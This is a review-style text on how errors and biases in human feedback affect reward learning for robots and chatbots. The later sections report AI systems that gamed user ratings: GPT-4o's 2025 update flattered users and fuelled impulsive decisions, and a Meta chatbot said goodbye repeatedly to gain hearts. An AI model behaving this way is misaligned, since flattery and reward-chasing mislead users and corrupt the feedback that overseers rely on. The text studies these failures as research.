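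Stochastic choice is the Boltzmann model from the first section, with β as the rater's precision. A short-sighted rater gives most weight to the end of a segment. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a 50-step segment, the last ten steps carry about 65 per cent of the weight.

Stochastic choice produces wrong answers mainly when two segments have similar returns, whereas mistakes are equally likely on any pair. With β = 1, a stochastic rater chooses the worse segment 38 per cent of the time when the returns differ by 0.5, but only 0.25 per cent of the time when they differ by 6. A rater with ε = 0.1 is wrong 10 per cent of the time in both cases. Most reward models are based on stochastic choice, which implies errors on close pairs and almost none on obvious ones. If a tenth of the answers on obvious pairs are wrong, the model can match that error rate only by setting the difference in return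 to ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, however large the true difference is. The model therefore underestimates large differences, and with few answers it may also rank the segments in the wrong order.

Cao and colleagues tested the effects of stochastic choices and reversed answers on a simulated button-pressing task. In an earlier version of their paper, their method performed well with stochastic choices, but reversing 10 per cent of the answers harmed it and left it only slightly better than PEBBLE, a standard algorithm for learning from comparisons. They also cite the B-Pref experiments as evidence that PEBBLE performs poorly with either error. Skipped and equal answers should do less damage, because they withhold information without misleading the algorithm. Short-sightedness matters most when the outcome of a segment depends on its beginning.

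A simulated rater's error rate depends on the scale of the scores as well as on β. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapted the five errors to raters who label single segments as good or bad. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a segment is good if it scores above 0.5. With β = 1, a stochastic rater calls a perfect segment good only 62 per cent of the time and calls the worst possible segment good 38 per cent of the time. These labels are close to random, although the same β produces a fairly reliable rater when returns differ by several points.

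All five errors also start from one true reward that never changes. One of them, short-sightedness, is a bias, but none represents a rater who scores generously, a rater whose standards rise over time, or two people who want different things from the robot.

### A crowd against a perfect rater

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared a perfect simulated rater with a crowd. A simulated two-legged walker learned to stand, walk or run from 1,000 labelled pairs of segments of its behaviour, in ten rounds of 100. In the human version, 50 people judged each pair. They could choose either segment, call the two equal, or say they could not tell, and the majority answer became the label. In total, 2,033 people in 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

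The table shows the walker's return as a share of the return of a walker trained directly on the hand-written reward over the same steps. The first row comes from a separate test in which the crowd and the program labelled identical pairs.

| Stage | Stand: crowd, program | Walk: crowd, program | Run: crowd, program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short training after one round | 0.66, 0.54 | 0.87, 0.69 | 1.01, 0.96 |
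| Full training up to the last round | 0.59, 0.60 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.40, 0.42 |
| Full training after the last round | 0.61, 0.96 | 0.80, 0.91 | 0.53, 0.60 |

In the first round, when the walker mostly flailed, it learned better from the crowd's labels than from the program's. The program always picked a winner, however small the margin, while people often rated two flailing segments equal. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that these equal ratings explain the crowd's advantage. The crowd's labels matched the program's for 71 per cent of pairs for standing, 75 per cent for walking and 58 per cent for running. Running had the lowest match but also the smallest difference in performance, so agreement with the program does not reliably predict how well labels train the walker.

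After the last round, the program's walkers pulled ahead. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people are less able to guide a robot once its behaviour is close to the target. This explanation fits walking, where the crowd's match with the program fell in the last two rounds. It fits standing less well, because the gap was largest there even though the match rose slightly towards the end and people agreed strongly with one another on most pairs. Across all tasks, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for many raters, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last.

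Random slips are an unlikely cause, because a majority of 50 removes most of them. If each person independently chooses the better segment only 60 per cent of the time, more than half of the 50 will choose it about 90 per cent of the time. Voting, like averaging, strengthens a shared bias instead of removing it. The remaining errors are mostly systematic, so the crowd may have judged good standing somewhat differently from the way the hand-written reward scored it. Metcalf and colleagues scored the walkers by that reward, which put the crowd at a disadvantage wherever the two differed.

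The hand-written reward can miss errors that people notice. Metcalf and colleagues saw that the "walk" their crowd had taught was a run, with both feet off the ground at once. The reward for this task, which Cao and colleagues print in full, rises with speed up to one metre per second and then stays level, with no penalty for running.

Cao and colleagues also asked five volunteers to compare segments in which a robot arm tried to open a window. The screen displayed both returns, which people could consult when they were unsure. In the paper's example comparisons, most people still preferred the segment with the lower return. These examples show that people sometimes disagree with the formula, but Cao and colleagues don't report how often. A test that uses the formula as ground truth would count every such answer as a mistake.

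Metcalf and colleagues still consider simulated raters useful for developing algorithms, but warn that conclusions about the final stage of training may not carry over to people. Their crowd of raters is also a poor model of a single owner at home, because no other raters would outvote the owner's random mistakes.

### Rescaling each person's scores

The most direct remedy for differences in generosity is to interpret each score relative to the same person's other scores. Yu and colleagues developed a method of this kind, called STEADY, for the 45 people who had rated their button-pressing robot from 0 to 10. It sorts a person's ratings into a positive and a negative group:

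1. The program splits the first 20 ratings at their average.
2. It tries each new rating in both groups and keeps it in the one that leaves the groups further apart. The measure of separation is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the ratings in one group would have to move to match the other.
3. It weights the rating by its position within its group. A rating on the far side of the group's average from the other group counts for about 1.5 to 2, and one on the near side for about 0.5 to 1.
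4. If the new rating could plausibly belong to either group, the program swaps the lowest positive rating with the highest negative one to reduce the overlap.

When the positive and negative ratings don't overlap, the Wasserstein distance between them is the difference between their averages. If a person's positive ratings so far are 7, 8 and 9 and their negative ones are 2, 3 and 4, the distance is 5. A new rating of 6 would leave a distance of 4.5 if it joined the positive group and 4.25 if it joined the negative one, so it counts as praise because that leaves the larger distance. For a generous person with positive ratings of 9, 10 and 10 and negative ratings of 5, 6 and 7, a 7 counts as criticism.

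Yu and colleagues gave the resulting labels and weights to TAMER, trained one model on each person's ratings, and ran each model ten times on the real robot. The possible return ranged from −50 to 14. Models trained with STEADY scored 4.22 points higher on average than models trained on the other group's good/bad judgments, and 5.12 points higher than models trained on the raw scores minus five. They also scored 4.99 points higher than models trained on ratings split at the middle of the scale. All three differences were statistically significant. Without STEADY, models trained on the scale ratings did slightly worse than those trained on good/bad judgments, so the benefit came from how STEADY processed the ratings.

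STEADY corrects for a general tendency to rate high or low, but it must assume that each person's scores contain both praise and criticism. It handles drift less well, because old ratings stay in the groups. The rule also favours the larger group, since one more rating hardly moves a large group's average. If a person has given 150 positive ratings averaging 8 and ten negative ones averaging 3, any new rating above about 3.3 joins the positive group. After a lot of praise, STEADY could therefore count even low ratings as praise. Yu and colleagues also compared each rating with the average of a moving window of 20 ratings, which adapts to drift quickly. This method did worst, scoring 6.07 points below STEADY. Like Lena's strategy, it turns about half of a good robot's ratings into criticism.

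*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* introduces R4, a method that uses only the order of the ratings, not fixed distances between them. R4 draws one attempt from each rating class the person used, predicts each attempt's return, and ranks the predictions from 0 upwards. The error is the average squared difference between these ranks and the person's classes. If the person put three attempts in classes 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. The ranks change smoothly with the predictions, so the program can calculate how to adjust the reward model. White and colleagues' earlier method, rating-based reinforcement learning, instead pulls all attempts in a class towards the same return.

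The paper also analyses what happens when ratings contain errors. If c is the rating that an attempt receives, μ is its average over repeated ratings and R̂ is the predicted rank, then

E[(R̂ − c)²] = (R̂ − μ)² + Var(c)

The last term doesn't depend on the reward model, so random error doesn't change which predictions are best. The predictions rank attempts correctly as long as better attempts receive higher ratings on average. This condition would fail if raters favored lively swings over better attempts.

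The analysis doesn't account for how the program draws attempts, which can magnify a mistaken rating. Suppose a person gives 100 ratings but uses the lowest class once and the highest 80 times. The single low-rated attempt appears in every draw, while each of the highest-rated attempts appears in one draw out of 80. If the low rating was a mistake, it has 80 times the influence of one of the highest ratings and never averages out.

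Uneven ratings of this kind are common. In the paper's test with eight human raters, people chose their own number of classes, from 4 to 12, and some used a class only once. Raters also often gave different ratings to attempts with similar returns. Seven people rated a simulated arm reaching for a target, and six rated a one-legged hopping robot. With 100 ratings per person, R4 produced an average final return of −27.7 for the arm, compared with −44.6 for White and colleagues' method. For the hopper, R4's average was 1,410, compared with 724 (p < 0.006 for both tasks). The results with human ratings were only slightly worse than those with simulated ratings.

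This is encouraging evidence that R4 tolerates the way real people use a rating scale. But seven of the eight raters had a background in computing or artificial intelligence, and their instructions described good and bad attempts. For the hopper, they were told that falling at once was worst, a single hop was better and several hops in a row were best. This gave everyone much the same rating strategy, which untrained users would have to work out for themselves. The instructions for the arm also favoured slow, controlled movement, which may partly explain why ratings differed when returns were similar.

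### Modelling uncertainty and choosing what to ask

To average out random error across similar attempts, Daniel and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value together with its uncertainty. The robot first reduces each attempt to a few measurements, which they call its outcome, such as the final distance from a target. The model then assumes that similar outcomes deserve similar ratings. It expresses the similarity of outcomes o and o′ as

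k(o, o′) = θ₀² exp(−(o − o′)² / (2θ₁²))

Here θ₀ sets how much merit varies and θ₁ how quickly similarity fades with distance. After a single rating y at outcome o, the predicted merit at o′ and its variance are

μ = k y / (θ₀² + β) and σ² = θ₀² − k² / (θ₀² + β)

where β is now the variance of the rating error. In an invented example, θ₀ is one star, θ₁ is 10 centimetres and the typical error is half a star, so β is 0.25. The person rates one swing a star above average.

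| Distance from the rated swing | Predicted merit | Uncertainty σ | σ/√β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 10 cm | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.68 |
| 20 cm | 0.11 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

The model predicts less than a full star even for the rated swing, because part of the rating may be error. The rating provides a fair amount of information about a swing that lands 10 centimetres away and very little about one that lands 20 centimetres away.

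After each round of attempts, the program picks the outcome whose rating would be most useful, typically one with a high predicted merit or a large uncertainty. It asks the person for a rating only if σ/√β exceeds a chosen limit. With a limit of 1.5, it would ask about a swing at 10 or 20 centimetres but not about a repeat of the rated one. After each new rating, it updates the model and picks again. It stops when it picks an outcome that the person has already rated or one that it can predict well enough. The optimiser then uses the predicted merits of all attempts as if they were ratings. Daniel and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a real robot that learned to grasp. The reward model learned from an expert's ratings of attempts to grasp a box could also be used to teach the robot to grasp a pestle.

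This approach handles random error and has to assume that errors average to zero and are about the same size everywhere. People probably violate the second assumption early in a session, while they are still working out what three stars should mean. Constant generosity also causes a problem. Daniel and colleagues' model predicts zero for outcomes far from any that have been rated, so Omar's extra star would make familiar swings look better than unfamiliar ones unless the program first subtracted his average.

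The choice of measurements can remove some differences in strategy between raters. If the outcome includes only distance, a rater's preference for lively swings looks like random error, as long as lively swings land no closer or further away than others. But the designer must then already know which measurements matter, and working that out is part of what human ratings were meant to replace.

### Filtering suspect answers

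A program can try to find wrong answers and ignore them, instead of averaging errors away. RIME, an algorithm that Cheng, Xiong and colleagues published in 2024, checks each answer against the current reward model. If the model gives option A a 95 per cent chance of being chosen over option B, the loss is −ln 0.95, or 0.05, when the person chooses A and −ln 0.05, or 3.0, when the person chooses B. RIME trains on answers with a low loss, sets aside doubtful ones, and reverses those that look almost certainly wrong. It filters leniently at first, because an untrained model can also give a high loss to a correct answer that it should learn from. The main tests used simulated raters that reversed up to 30 per cent of their answers.

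Li, Das and Taylor (2024) developed CANDERE-COACH, a noise-robust form of COACH that uses a learned classifier to filter feedback on single actions. They report successful learning when up to 40 per cent of the feedback was wrong. In the original COACH, which has no such filter, if a share ε of positive and negative signals is reversed at random, the average update shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its normal size. At 40 per cent, the average update is a fifth of its normal size while the random variation stays about the same, so the learner would need roughly 25 times as much feedback for an equally reliable update.

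Both filters depend on correct answers outnumbering wrong ones and following a pattern that the model can learn. This assumption holds when the errors are random reversals, but not when the rater is biased. A person who always prefers lively swings gives consistent answers, so the filter has no basis for removing them. If a teacher's standard changes and they start to criticise a detour that they used to praise, the new feedback conflicts with the old, and a filter may discard the answers that reflect what the teacher wants now.

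Disagreement between people may also indicate a bad label. Metcalf and colleagues trained walkers on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random.

| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random pairs | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 pairs with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 pairs with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

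Training on the pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results, so agreement is some indication of label quality. But training on the pairs with the highest agreement gave worse results than training on random pairs in two of the three tasks, probably because people agree most on obvious pairs, from which a reward model can learn little. The selection also did not fully separate the two groups. Only 173 pairs were left after the removal of those that people could not judge, so the highest and lowest groups shared 27 pairs.

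### Limiting what feedback can control

Another way to protect a robot from bad feedback is to give the feedback a smaller role. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that does this, called HuGE (human-guided exploration). People choose which of two situations the robot has reached seems closer to the goal, and a model learns a rough measure of progress from their answers. The robot returns to a promising situation it has reached before and explores from there.

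The robot learns its movements separately, from records of its own attempts, without using the human answers as a reward. Each record is a correct example of how to reach the place where the robot ended up. A wrong answer can therefore send the robot to explore an unhelpful place, but the robot cannot learn from it that a bad movement is good. Torne and colleagues collected answers from 109 non-experts in 13 countries, and used the method for simulated tasks and for real robot arms that learned to draw and to move objects.

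HuGE can tolerate random errors and even some bias in the feedback, because the robot also explores at random and may reach the goal anyway. Bad guidance slows learning, however, and on a long task that random exploration would almost never complete, the delay could exceed any reasonable session. The method also assumes that the task has a goal the robot can recognise. It therefore suits opening a drawer better than playing a drumbeat that sounds good, because success at the drumbeat depends on a person's judgment.

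*Residual Reward Models* gives human feedback more influence. The designer supplies a rough starting reward, such as the distance between gripper and object, and the program learns a correction to it from people's comparisons. The correction for each step must lie between −1 and 1. A useful starting reward keeps the robot's early behaviour sensible while there are few comparisons. On the window task, the robot learned better from the volunteers' 400 comparisons when it had such a starting reward.

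Cao and colleagues tested how far comparisons could override the starting reward by reversing its sign, so that it favoured moving away from the target. With correct answers from a simulated rater, the robot still learned to unlock a door in every run, though more slowly than a robot with no starting reward. The correction takes the starting reward as an input, so the program could learn that lower values were better. Comparisons can therefore make up for a designer's error, but consistently biased comparisons could presumably also reverse a good formula, so the limit of −1 to 1 gives little protection against a biased rater.

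### Grouping people who want the same thing

None of these remedies helps when people want different things. Kim and colleagues sort users into a small number of groups and train one robot policy for each group. They have in mind products such as powered exoskeletons, for which a company would have to test every policy before release and so could not afford one per customer. Each user labels a few segments as good or bad. The method, PREC, then works as follows:

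1. A neural network learns to predict how the robot's state changes from one step to the next. It uses everyone's recordings but no labels, so labelling errors cannot affect it.
2. The program creates one reward model per group on top of this network.
3. It assigns each user to the group whose reward model best predicts that user's labels.
4. It retrains each reward model, giving full weight to the group's own members and a weight of 0.05 to everyone else, so that a very small group does not overfit. It then returns to the third step, for eight rounds in all.

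For example, suppose a user labels four segments good, good, bad and bad. One group's model gives these segments a 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 chance of being good, and another's gives 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The probability of the user's labels is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.31, under the first model and 0.04 under the second, so the user joins the first group. If the user had marked the first segment bad by mistake, the probabilities would be 0.08 and 0.10, so the user would join the wrong group. With 50 labels per person, a single mistake rarely changes which group a user joins.

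Kim and colleagues tested PREC with 30 simulated users, who each gave different weights to three qualities, such as energy efficiency, posture and regularity of gait. They evaluated the groups with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when users are much more similar to others in their group than to anyone outside it. PREC scored slightly higher than the best alternative with two groups (0.64 against 0.62) and far higher with five (0.54 against 0.27).

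Policies for three or five groups also satisfied the simulated users, including the least satisfied 30 per cent, better than a single shared policy or a separate policy for each user. This largely remained true when errors changed 16 or 28 per cent of the labels. Pooling labels only within each group reduces random error while preserving differences in strategy between groups. Two groups would be enough for Ruth and Fay, whose star ratings cancelled out when pooled.

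The simulated users differed only in taste, however. All of them called a segment good if it scored above 0.5 by their own standard. Real people also differ in strictness, so two people who rank every segment identically may disagree about whether the ones in the middle are good. PREC has no separate measure of strictness, so it might put these two people in different groups and train different policies for them, although both want the same behaviour. Estimating a threshold for each user would probably fix this, but the program would then have to learn one more number from that user's few labels.

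## Ratings from ordinary users in deployed systems

Kim and colleagues intend PREC for a company's customers, but their simulated customers labelled every segment the program showed them. Real customers rate only when they want to. Each person in the Pepper sessions scored all 82 movements because an experimenter had asked them to. At home, the same person might score only a swing they especially liked or one that broke something.

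A short calculation shows what this choice does to the ratings. Suppose that a share s of a system's responses satisfies the user, who rates a satisfying response with probability a and an unsatisfying one with probability b. The share of positive ratings is then

sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

| Invented case | Satisfying responses | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Positive ratings |
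|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Mostly complaints | 90% | 1% | 10% | 47% |
| Better system, less praise | 95% | 0.4% | 10% | 43% |

In the last row the system has improved but its ratings have got worse, because satisfied users no longer bother to praise it. Collecting more ratings of this kind would make the 43 per cent figure more precise but would not remove the distortion. An operator who knew a and b could correct for it, but the ratings alone don't reveal these values, because users who stay silent leave no record of whether they were satisfied. Asking a random sample of users would help if most of them answered.

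If a and b are the same for every response, better responses still get a larger share of positive ratings, so an optimiser that uses only how responses rank would mainly learn more slowly. The damage is greater when some responses prompt people to rate and others don't, for reasons unrelated to quality.

### Cobot's regular teachers

Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where members met in virtual rooms to talk. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes how it learned from the members' rewards between 10 May and 10 October 2000. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as staying silent, introducing two members to each other, commenting on the mood of the room or starting a "roll call", a word game in which people join in on a phrase that someone has just used.

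Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish Cobot. Hugging or spanking it also counted, but for less, since members had long done both, sometimes in play. Cobot credited all feedback to its latest unprompted action, so a reward for answering a question went to the wrong action. It learned a separate policy for each member and combined the policies of those present, so that one keen member could not control its behavior alone.

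In five months Cobot took 63,123 actions, and about one in twenty (3,171) received a reward or punishment. The feedback came from 254 people, but 218 of them responded to 20 actions or fewer and only 15 responded to 50 or more. One member, whom the researchers call User M, responded to 594 actions, nearly a fifth of those that received feedback.

Cobot learned a clear preference for only a few of these people. Its policy for User M chose roll calls 99 per cent of the time. Its policy for User S, who had responded to 69 actions, chose comments on the room 38 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Both policies matched the rewards each user had given, and Cobot's behaviour shifted towards a user's preference when that user entered the room. The policies for most members stayed close to random. Twenty responses spread over nine actions make about two per action, which is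 too few to reveal anything but a very strong preference.

The preferences Cobot learned for a few members depended on the situation. One disliked roll calls mainly when Cobot kept repeating them, and another seemed to want different things when alone with Cobot in its own room. These people would look inconsistent in a table that listed rewards only by action.

Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, which in most reinforcement learning would mean that the learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues give two other explanations. Members grew bored with actions they had once enjoyed, and satisfied people stopped giving feedback. Users M and S gave less feedback over time, although Cobot had learned what they liked. Their rewards and punishments both declined, so they had not simply turned against it. But they may have been tired of rating rather than satisfied, and the records don't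 show which.

### Thumbs and flattery

The largest documented case of user ratings making a system behave worse is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

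OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more specific. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this new signal weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

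This can happen even if the main signal doesn't change. Suppose an honest answer scores 7 on the main signal and 5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 8. If thumbs ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the combined score is 7 − 2w for the honest answer and 6 + 2w for the flattering one. Training favours the flattering answer when w is greater than a quarter.

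OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It published neither the weights nor a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal. The two accounts are good evidence that the ratings contributed, since the company was well placed to find another cause, but they don't show how much the ratings contributed.

The error in these ratings was a bias toward flattery. Suppose 70 per cent of raters approve of an honest answer and 73 per cent approve of a flattering one. With 100 ratings of each, the flattering answer scores higher about two times in three. With 10,000 of each, it does so practically every time. More ratings therefore make the optimiser follow the users' slight preference for flattery more reliably.

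The tests before release had much the same weakness. OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users and judged it partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by which answers they preferred. The users liked it, and the company's other evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. These were the only warnings against the release, and OpenAI overruled them because the user results were positive.

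OpenAI then decided that behaviour problems could block a release even when the figures looked good. It added tests for flattery, gave hands-on testing more weight, and planned an early trial phase for volunteers. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, says OpenAI has changed how it uses feedback and is improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but does not explain how.

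Users of Anthropic's Claude show a similar tendency. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Claude that could distort a person's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. In user-submitted feedback, such conversations got a thumbs-up more often than average. The most common type of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them, and a thumbs-up given on reading the draft could not have reflected that regret.

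### Hearts for saying goodbye

Meta published figures that OpenAI did not. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart that people can attach to a reply from Meta's chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and counted every reply without one as a zero, so a satisfied user who left no heart had the same effect as an annoyed user.

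The ratings were predictable in aggregate. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. Han and colleagues then trained three versions with different weights on hearts and fixed weights on helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million messages from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
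|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A second reward model, trained on the judgments of expert raters, produces the helpfulness score. The goodbyes arise because users choose when to give a heart, and they often do so as they leave a conversation. Replies containing "bye" had therefore received hearts twice as often as the average reply. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

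But goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. Even if every added "bye" doubled a reply's chance of a heart, the rise from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent would produce only about 2 per cent more hearts, while the actual increase was 28 per cent. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, since the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Whether that is a bias depends on what the chatbot is for, since someone who wants company may reasonably prefer the warmer version.

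Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But people who enjoy a chatbot will both give hearts and come back, so this correlation doesn't show that training a chatbot to get more hearts makes anyone return.

### What people write back

Many users who never press a rating button still react in words, by pointing out an error or repeating a request. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The model classified 82 per cent as containing no clear feedback, 17 per cent as negative and 1 per cent as positive. The people who taught Sophie to bake a cake mostly gave praise, so the bias towards positive feedback can reverse when people are not asked to teach.

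Peng and colleagues extracted 186,000 usable reactions from the wider collection, sorted them into four levels of satisfaction and trained reward models on them. The larger model scored 69.7 on a hard test of whether a model rates correct answers above stylish ones, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8. It beat only one of the eight on another standard test. Spontaneous reactions therefore contain a good deal of usable information, at least after heavy filtering.

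A small amount of biased feedback was enough to do harm. The filtering program had found 572 complaints about justified refusals, about 0.3 per cent of the data, and corrected their labels. When the researchers left these labels uncorrected, the smaller version's score for recognising a proper refusal fell from 90.4 to 28.5. Its score for preferring a helpful answer when the request was harmless rose from 72 to 97, so it had apparently learned to rate refusals lower in general. The same number of random errors across the 186,000 items would have had little effect.

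Reward models also improved when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users. Having more users can cancel out individual errors, but not a complaint that most of them share.

Researchers disagree about how much such reactions add to training. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had objected to, either from scratch or with the objection included. They then trained smaller models on the results. With one of these models and the WildChat data, including the objections raised the score on a set of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10, but lowered it from 28.0 to 23.4 on a set of longer, harder ones. Praise was even less reliable, because some users praised the chatbot for complying with harmful requests, to encourage it.

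In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply that the feedback is useful and that automated judges miss its benefit. They had two models revise 1,000 answers from real conversations. When given the user's objection, the larger model resolved 89 per cent of the problems, compared with 70 per cent without it. The smaller model resolved 53 per cent with the objection and 26 per cent without it. In cases where only the revision made with feedback solved the problem, a judge that had not been shown the objection preferred that revision 34 per cent of the time for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller.

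The first result partly follows from how success was measured. A problem counted as solved if the answer did what the user had asked, and only one of the two revisions started from that request. The automated check also agreed poorly with a human annotator on the real conversations (κ = 0.24). It agreed well (κ = 0.81) in a second experiment with planted errors, where feedback helped again, but that feedback was written by a language model with access to the error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show convincingly that a model can use an accurate objection, but their evidence that ordinary users supply one is weaker.

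Much of what users supply is also personal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filter classified only 47.9 per cent of the objections as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, someone who requests a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan has given the chatbot good information, but only about their own preference. Liu and colleagues similarly found that their judge preferred the answer written using the objection in 19 per cent of cases when it saw only the original request, and in 48 per cent when it also saw the objection.

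### From chat messages to robot movements

There appears to be no published account of a household or service robot that learns its movements from its owners' everyday ratings. The closest evidence comes from chat systems, and it applies best to who rates and when. If an owner rated as rarely as LambdaMOO's members did, Pepper would need about 1,600 swings to collect the 80 ratings of a laboratory session. If the owner rated as rarely as Meta's users gave hearts, it would need 80,000. An owner who is deliberately teaching the robot would surely rate more often, but perhaps only until the robot performs tolerably.

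Chat ratings are much weaker evidence of how accurately people would judge a movement. People who ask a chatbot for advice often cannot check the answer, so a pleasant tone can easily affect their rating. In the Pepper study, participants could see whether the ball landed in the cup, and all of them gave every hit five stars. Pepper's swings also involved no words that could flatter them.

The amount of data also matters. A preference of three percentage points is too small to detect in 80 ratings from one owner, so a robot that learns only from that person would probably never learn to exploit it. A manufacturer that pooled ratings from a million homes could train all its robots to exploit it. The danger would be greatest for tasks whose results are partly hidden. Owners who rate a cleaning robot by the floor they can see would teach it to neglect the space under the sofa, and more ratings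 would make it clean the visible floor more thoroughly.
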